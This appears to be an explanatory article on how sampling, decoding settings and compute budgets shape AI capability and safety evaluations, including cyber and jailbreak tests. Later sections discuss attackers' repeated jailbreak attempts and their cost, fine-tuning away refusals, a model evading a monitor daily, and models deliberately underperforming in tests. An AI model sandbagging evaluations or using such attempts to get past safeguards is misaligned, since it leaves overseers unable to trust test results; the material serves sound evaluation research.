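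A pass@k of zero is weak evidence that training will fail. Fine-tuning on a few worked examples can be enough for a model to start producing correct answers, which is one reason evaluators fine-tune models when they look for hidden abilities. There may also be too few test problems to reveal correct answers that the model will sometimes produce during training. Gemma produced no correct answers in 9,600 samples on Qu's 150 test problems, but at least six in 128,000 samples on the training problems.

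## What a single greedy run shows about capability

Gemma's six successes in 128,000 samples would almost certainly not appear in an ordinary benchmark run. Some benchmarks score only one greedily decoded output per task.

Repeating a greedy test adds almost no information, because the model produces nearly the same output each time. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code for 3D objects, outputs at temperature zero were nearly identical across three repeats.

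A greedy failure also doesn't limit how often a model can succeed under sampling. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 34% of the time, B 33% and C 33%. A always leads to a wrong answer, and B and C always lead to the correct one. Greedy decoding always picks A and fails, but 66% of samples are correct. If the probability were split among more tokens and only the most likely one led to a wrong answer, the success rate could be close to 100%.

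Sampled failures do give a limit. After *n* failures, the 95% upper confidence limit is the success rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that all *n* samples fail, is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in another 100 tries, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
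| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Even after 100 failures, a model could have a success rate of 3% and would then probably succeed if someone tried another 100 times.

A limit found in a test holds only for the decoding settings used. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-9B on 100 software issues. With top-*p* truncation at 0.9, the agent resolved 36 issues at a temperature of 1, one at 1.5 and none at 2, where its commands soon turned into garbled text.

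### Greedy decoding against the average sample

In 2024, greedy decoding usually scored higher than a typical sample. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared the greedy output with the average of up to 128 samples at a temperature of 1, without truncation. These are some of their results for school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval), in percent:

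| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, average sample | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |

One exception was AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simple open-ended requests, on which most models did slightly better with sampling. The decoding method could also change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B narrowly beat Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost to it under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

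But with a perfect choice among several samples, Llama-3-8B beat GPT-4-Turbo on both benchmarks in the table. On GSM8K, it also did so when a reward model chose among only eight samples.

Greedy decoding can beat the average sample and still do much worse than the best of several samples. Suppose a model solves three tasks in 70%, 60% and 20% of samples, and greedy decoding solves only the first two. Greedy decoding then scores 67% and the average sample scores 50%, because greedy decoding always solves the two tasks that samples usually solve. But it never solves the third. With ten samples per task, the chance that at least one is correct averages 96% across the three tasks. Part of greedy decoding's lead over the average sample in 2024 probably came from the high temperature of the samples.

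A correct greedy answer doesn't guarantee a high success rate either. On one GSM8K question, Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was correct but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. In the question, a boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class attended. He must attend at least six, so he can miss four. The greedy output worked out that each class cost $6, subtracted that 6 from the ten classes and answered 4. The reasoning is wrong and the answer is correct by luck, though Song and colleagues present it as a case in which greedy decoding solves the problem.

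### Greedy decoding with reasoning models

The 2024 result reverses for many open reasoning models, mainly because greedy decoding makes them repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Roush and colleagues tested models in thinking mode on two sets of competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Greedy decoding was the worst option on both sets, and 50% to 61% of its outputs ended in loops.

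*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports a similar loss for a small reasoning model on mathematics. The loss was much smaller in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the logic benchmark ProsQA, and almost zero in *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use.

| Models and test | Greedy | Sampling | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, AIME and HMMT | 30.6% | 39.6% | 1.0 |
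| Four models, AIME and the hardest MATH-500 problems | 42.1% | 58.2% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 61.7% | 73.3% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, ProsQA | 95.0% | 97.2% | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B, tool use | 75.5% | 75.6% | above zero |

A little randomness may be enough to avoid most loops. The sampling results in the first two rows use top-*nσ*, a rule that keeps only tokens whose raw scores are within one standard deviation of the highest. When Roush and colleagues measured this rule on stories, it usually left only one token, so it acted like greedy decoding at most steps. Yet on the mathematics problems, only 3% to 21% of outputs sampled with it ended in loops.

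Loops are also more common on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model under greedy decoding looped in 51% of its outputs on the hardest AIME problems and 13% on the easiest. Greedy tests of such models are therefore least informative on problems near the limit of the models' ability.

Stronger models may lose less quality under greedy decoding. In *3DCodeBench*, temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 gave indistinguishable quality for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, while the smaller Flash Lite did clearly best at 0.7. Greedy decoding also made the Flash models use many more thinking tokens, with Flash Lite using about 63,000 per task when creating objects from text descriptions. A greedy run can therefore produce a normal score while using far more tokens.

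### Settings that developers recommend and benchmarks use

Developers of reasoning models generally advise against greedy decoding. They usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning.

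Benchmarks use different decoding settings. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) follows the recommendations for each model family, with a temperature of 0.6 and *p* = 0.95 for most text-only reasoning models and greedy decoding for one base model. *ToolFailBench* sets the temperature to zero for every model. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, ran GPT-5.4 at its provider's default temperature of 1.0, while its requests to six other models set the temperature to zero. Differences between GPT-5.4's scores and those of the other models may therefore partly reflect the settings.

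A request for greedy decoding may also have no effect. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature, top-*p* and top-*k* settings, and that Google plans for later models to reject requests that include them. A tester who sets the temperature to zero on either model still gets an ordinary response, and so could report a sampled result as a greedy one.

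Testers who can't control the settings can still repeat the test. The independent tester Artificial Analysis lists the number of repeats for each evaluation in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Calculating the probability of a rare output

Sampling is a slow way to estimate the probability of a rare output. Testers who know the output's exact wording and can read the model's token probabilities can calculate it directly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, to measure how much of each book a model had memorised.

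The usual test of memorisation gives a model the start of a passage from its training data, continues it by greedy decoding and checks whether the result matches the original exactly. Cooper and colleagues used a different procedure:

1. They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book and used the first 50 as the prompt.
2. They gave the model the whole passage in a single pass, which yields the probability of each token given the real text before it.
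3. They adjusted these probabilities for a temperature of 1 and top-*k* truncation with *k* = 40, then multiplied those of the last 50 tokens.
4. They moved ten characters forward in the book and repeated the procedure.

They counted a passage as memorised if the product was at least 0.1%. Finding such a passage by sampling could take thousands of attempts.

A greedy test can miss passages that sampling would often produce. Suppose 49 of a passage's 50 tokens have a probability of 99% each, and the remaining token has 40% while a wrong token in its place has 45%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token and fails the test, but sampling reproduces the passage 24% of the time.

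Greedy decoding is certain to reproduce a passage whose probability is above 50%, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above 50%. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book, passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the text, those with at least 10% covered 75%, and those with at least 1% covered 91%. Greedy decoding might reproduce some of the passages below 50%, but it could also miss many of them.

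The opposite error is also possible. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 60% and is the most probable at its step, greedy decoding reproduces the passage perfectly, while sampling would reproduce it about once in 120 billion attempts.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether their threshold excluded chance matches by applying the procedure to four books published after Llama 3.1 was trained. The only passages above the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places. In one of these books, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

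The result also depends on the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Text that is improbable under one prompt may therefore be probable under another.

In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the full collection, so an average over many books would have hidden this result. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers used beam search to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Their program intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped.

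Measuring the probability of one exact wording is less useful for most questions about capability. The probability of one known solution to a mathematics problem is only a lower limit on the model's success rate, and it may be negligible even when the model usually answers correctly.

### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent process refunds unattended needs it to succeed every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed on all of ten attempts only 35% of the time.

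In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and an attempt passed only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state. The last column of the table uses the paper's counts of tasks solved on all 20 attempts.

| Model | Average attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times |
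|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average score, but the tasks Astra solved on every attempt outnumbered Kimi-K3's by more than three to one, while Kimi-K3 solved far more tasks at least once. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar difference in coding agents with only three attempts per task. Scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task on all three attempts rather than at least one.

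The published pass^20 scores are higher for most of these models (30.6% for GPT-5.4, for example). Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task solved in 19 of 20 runs still counts as 0.36 of a success. This estimate is too high on average, but it can distinguish between models even when none of them solves a hard task in all 20 runs.

Twenty successes or twenty failures in a row are not enough to prove that an agent is reliable or incapable. Twenty successes give a 95% lower limit of 86% on the success rate, by the same calculation as for failures. Some of the variation also came from the simulated user, a language model whose wording changed between attempts.

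Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts at the same tasks make the average score only slightly more precise. For Claude Opus 5, the standard error was 1.9 percentage points with 20 attempts, and the variance formula in Milletarì and Kundu's *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives about 2.1 for a single attempt. The other 19 attempts were useful mainly for the information in the last two columns of the table.

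### Two models compared on six measures

Suppose two models take the same test. For half of the tasks, model A succeeds in 95% of its samples, and it never solves the rest. For 60% of the tasks, model B succeeds in half of its samples, and for the other 40% it succeeds in a tenth. Greedy decoding solves the first group of tasks for each model.

Selection also needs a verifier. The strong verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. The weak verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, close to the rates Iyengar measured for a single call to a language-model judge on MATH-500. With either verifier, the system samples ten outputs and returns one of the accepted ones at random.

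| Measure | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | How often is the one greedy output correct? | 50% | **60%** |
| pass@1 | How often is one sample correct? | **47.5%** | 34% |
| pass@10 | How often is at least one of ten samples correct? | 50% | **86%** |
| Accuracy after strong selection | How often does a user get a correct output when a good verifier chooses? | 50% | **71%** |
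| Accuracy after weak selection | How often does a user get one when a poor verifier chooses? | **49%** | 45% |
| pass^10 | How often are all ten samples correct? | **30%** | 0.06% |

Each model scores better on three of the six measures. Model B is better for writing programs that a good test suite can check, because it produces a correct output for far more tasks. That advantage disappears if the only available verifier accepts half of all wrong outputs. Model A is better for someone who takes the first sample, and much better for a process that has to succeed ten times in a row.

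Greedy accuracy is the right measure if the finished product will use greedy decoding. Testers need pass@k to find out whether a model can do a task at all, and they should report it with the number of samples and the decoding settings. They should choose *k* to match the number of attempts users could realistically make.

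## Bringing out rare successes in evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a company may test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. A person trying to do this might rewrite a prompt hundreds of times, leave an agent running for days, or keep the one output in a thousand that works. A safety evaluation therefore needs to estimate the best performance such a person could get. If the estimate is too low, the company may release the model without safeguards it needs.

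Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the main methods as better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing among several outputs, programs that guide the model through a task, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

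The best performance also depends on who is using the model. AISI points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Subject knowledge helps with writing prompts and judging the outputs. Someone without it might receive one correct plan among twenty drafts and not recognise it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that two chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it zero, the score for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches. Testers who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

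### What a person could extract and what the model might do

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a capability evaluation as a way to estimate an upper limit on harm in a particular deployment. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds similar test tasks, gets the best performance it can from the model on them, and uses the results to estimate an upper limit on the original measure.

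Elicitation can put an upper bound on what a human user could achieve by prompting, fine-tuning or otherwise working with a model. A team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the bound is believable if the team has at least as much skill and time as the attackers do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The same team could not stand in for everyone who might download an open-weight model and improve it over several years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can at least repeat the test as elicitation methods improve.

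The second is what the model itself might do, because something in real use could trigger dangerous behaviour that the tests did not, even without a malicious user. To estimate the limit, testers replace the model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. This is difficult partly because a model could deliberately underperform in tests, which would make a low score misleading.

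### Choosing a measure and working out the cost

Pass@k is the right measure when failed attempts do the attacker little harm and success is easy to recognise. For example, an attacker with a copy of some software can test each attempted exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) on a private computer. If the attacker has only one chance, for instance because a failed attack would alert the defenders, the single-attempt success rate is a better measure. Pass^k is the relevant measure for a model that has to get past a monitor every day without being caught, because it needs to succeed every time.

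For safeguards, one failure among many attempts may be enough to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports how resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, varies with the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. When the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if none of them gets unsafe help. The model's pass rate is therefore pass^*n*, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@*n*.

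Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. At that rate, an attacker who drew ten such requests at random would get past the model at least once 59% of the time. This figure covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring in production.

The security company Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success takes 50 runs on average and costs about $500. But there is a 36% chance that the first 50 runs all fail, and an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success would need to budget for 149 runs, or $1,490.

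Checking the outputs can cost more than generating them. If checking each output took $100 of an expert's time, the same success would cost $5,500 on average. If a program could check them almost for free, the cost would stay close to $500.

Whether a rare success matters then depends on how much the attacker can spend. A criminal group could easily afford $500. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the average cost of a success would be $1 million even if checking were free, which would be too much for most individuals but not for a government.

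### What each method does to the probability of success

Elicitation methods can change a model's probabilities or give a rare output more chances to appear.

| Method | Effect on a good output | Who could use it | How it can mislead testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and examples | Changes its probability by changing the text before it | Anyone with access | Testers may never find the prompt that works best |
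| Repeated sampling with selection | Leaves its probability per sample unchanged but draws more samples | Anyone who can pay for the samples and recognise a success | The tester's checker may be better than the user's |
| Longer runs with tools | Can make success more likely by letting the model test and correct its work | Anyone who can pay for an agent to run for longer | A low limit may stop runs that would have succeeded |
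| Fine-tuning | Changes the model's parameters, which can make good outputs common | Anyone with the model's weights or fine-tuning access | The training may teach an ability the model lacked |

Changing the prompt can have a large effect without any new training. Cooper and colleagues extracted much more of *Beloved* by using longer prompts. Examples in a prompt can also show a model which method or format to use.

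A model may also give a low probability to a good answer because its developer trained it to refuse the request. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version that lacks this training. Redwood Research notes that fine-tuning on very few examples can remove refusals, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule. A large improvement from a few examples therefore suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

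If the fine-tuning tasks are nearly identical to the test tasks, the model may learn the skill from them, so success on the test may not show that it already had the skill. Tasks that are too different may fail to correct whatever was holding the model back.

Training a model to imitate people can also be a poor way to bring out its best work. According to Redwood Research, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. An agent trained to imitate the experts might lose a strategy that suits it. Reinforcement learning could preserve or improve that strategy, but it needs some successful attempts to learn from.

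### Larger budgets for cyber tasks

Many evaluations stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or turns. These limits used to make little difference because older models soon got stuck. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular report that the limits began to matter more with models released in November 2025.

AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on part of their private sets of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed earlier parts of a run so the agent could keep working after its context window filled up.

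The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have counted these tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, another 10 points would take a budget of about 180 million tokens.

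Individual runs were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. An evaluator's main expense is repeating long runs on many tasks.

As the token budget for each run grows, the average number of tokens used per success first falls and then rises. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success takes many tokens. A larger budget gives more runs time to finish, but beyond some point the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The budget that minimizes tokens per success is the most efficient for an attacker who can start again, but it may be too small to reveal the hardest tasks the model can solve.

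AISI notes that these findings cover only cyber tasks, cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the agent software, and come from too few runs to measure success rates precisely. It also mentions results from the independent evaluator METR which suggest that the gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

### One long run or several short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens allows one long run or 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. In AISI's illustration, one long run solves 30% of tasks, and a short run solves 5% on average. If short runs had the same 5% chance on every task, 25 of them would solve 72% of tasks. But if short runs always solved the easiest 5% of tasks and never the rest, repeating them would add nothing.

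After the cyber tasks, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 large budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and let them submit many answers in each run. The table shows how often at least one answer was correct when a model used its whole budget on one run, and when it divided the same budget among ten.

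| Benchmark | One long run | Ten runs with a tenth of the budget each |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Starting again helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where the models had no tools and could finish an attempt quickly. HealthBench gives partial credit, so success there means scoring above the median of 0.38. On the other three benchmarks, ten short runs did better than one long run only near the largest budgets tested, because at smaller budgets the short runs ended before making enough progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did better with one long run, but the test included only 12 problems.

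Larger budgets also helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, but raising it from about 16 million to 30 million improved SWE-Bench Pro scores by only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues also reused earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so these tests did not measure the models' best performance.

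Small budgets can hide progress between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving as the budget grew. Across benchmarks, newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Their gains in token efficiency were less consistent.

To exclude lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. The rule is sensible for comparing models, but it misses most rare successes. A task that a model solves in 10% of runs would meet the threshold only 8% of the time.

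### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Testers may try a thousand prompts on a model that will later receive millions. Even if none of the thousand produces a dangerous answer, a later one might. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this risk. Their method forecasts how dangerous the worst of many new prompts will be, whereas the method of Kazdan and colleagues forecasts the results of more attempts at the same tasks.

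The method starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that seems harmless in a single test may have a probability of 0.01%. Small probabilities add up when there are many prompts. If prompt *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and each prompt produces one output, the chance of at least one dangerous output from *n* prompts is

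$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the same formula as for pass@k.

To forecast the most dangerous prompts, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

Here ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and *a* and *b* are the fitted numbers. Extending the line forecasts ψₙ for values of *n* larger than the number of prompts tested. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line for many distributions, though not all.

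In an invented example, testers try 1,000 prompts and find that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds (from −6 to −4).

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
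| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, with prompts asking for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they falsely reassure developers.

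Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful answer in more than half of its samples.

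They also applied the method to the model's own behaviour. They wrote 100,000 sets of developer instructions and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any set made the model choose actions such as seeking power. For individual questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

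The forecasts have been checked only up to about 1,000 times the number of prompts in the test. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from their failures would break this assumption, and the real risk could then be much higher than the forecast.

### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's September system card gives the number of attempts and the budget for several cyber tests. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine used by the Chrome browser, Mythos 5.1 had five attempts at each flaw and up to 300 turns per attempt. Anthropic ran the whole test twice, once letting the agent stop whenever it chose and once using software that prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early without full success.

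The extra encouragement raised the average number of milestones reached from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Across both versions, the agent fully succeeded in 222 of 410 runs, meaning it could run any code. Publishing both averages lets readers see how much stopping too soon lowered the score.

Anthropic also reports results for ExploitGym, a larger set of real security flaws, with time limits of two and six hours. A successful exploit must retrieve a secret, which is easy to check automatically. The same language model that wrote the exploit then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw, so this judgment is weaker evidence than the retrieval of the secret.

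On a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic reports average success rates over 250 attempts of 98.0% for Mythos 5.1 and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5. Repeated sampling could add at most 2 points to Mythos 5.1's score. Pass@k matters less as success becomes common, and a harder test would be more informative.

Test results also depend on which version of the model a developer uses. Anthropic ran some biology tests on an earlier helpful-only version because the final one might refuse. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The cyber tests used Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. In the publicly available Fable 5.1, blocked cyber requests usually go to an older model, so an ordinary user would get much weaker help than the published scores suggest.

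OpenAI similarly reports Astra's cyber results for the version available to users with special access, not the default version. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra scored 39.0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an overview of the model. The newer flaws may also be harder, so the drop does not show how much of the original score came from having seen the material in training.

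Scores for more than one attempt can show whether a model keeps failing the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of programs without their source code, noze reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task and its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Its failures were therefore heavily concentrated on particular tasks.

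The safety thresholds are less specific about attempts. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, number of attempts or budget. Evaluators who agree on every result could therefore still disagree about whether a model that succeeds once in 200 expensive runs has crossed the threshold.

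McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, comparing models at the same budgets, and stating how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it gets. AISI notes that some organisations already publish their limits, but not consistently.

### When a perfect checker overstates the risk

An objection to using pass@k in safety evaluations is that it relies on an answer key to identify successes, and an attacker could not identify them without one. When useful plans are rare, even a user who judges plans fairly accurately may accept more useless plans than useful ones, as happens with imperfect verifiers. If acting on a bad plan is expensive or dangerous, the model's rare successes may be of little help.

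An evaluation's checker may also misjudge which outputs work. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by DNA suppliers. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject working designs and accept faulty ones, and it plans to stop using the test. A model could get a high pass@k on such a test largely with designs that would fail in a laboratory.

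The objection is much weaker when attackers have a reliable checker. McFadyen and colleagues consider perfect feedback most realistic for tasks where running code, checking a formal proof or using a tool reveals whether an answer is right. Hacking is often such a task, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked. Perfect feedback is less realistic for open-ended questions that need expert judgment.

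Their experiments compared two versions of the software. One reported whether each answer was correct, and the other confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 against 12.7 points), and the feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

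But even the version without feedback relied on a perfect checker afterwards, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

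Another reply is that a safety evaluation is meant to set an upper limit, so it should allow for attackers with better checkers than the testers expect. A success that is rare today may also become common after further training. However, greatly overestimating a capability can also do harm, because safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or block some of this work, including that of people defending computer systems.

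Evaluators can reduce the disagreement by publishing the single-attempt rate, pass@k, and the success rate with a checker that the expected attacker would have. For software exploits, pass@k and the success rate with that checker should be close. For a weapons plan that only a specialist could judge, a novice's success rate may be much closer to the single-attempt rate, while a specialist's may approach pass@k.
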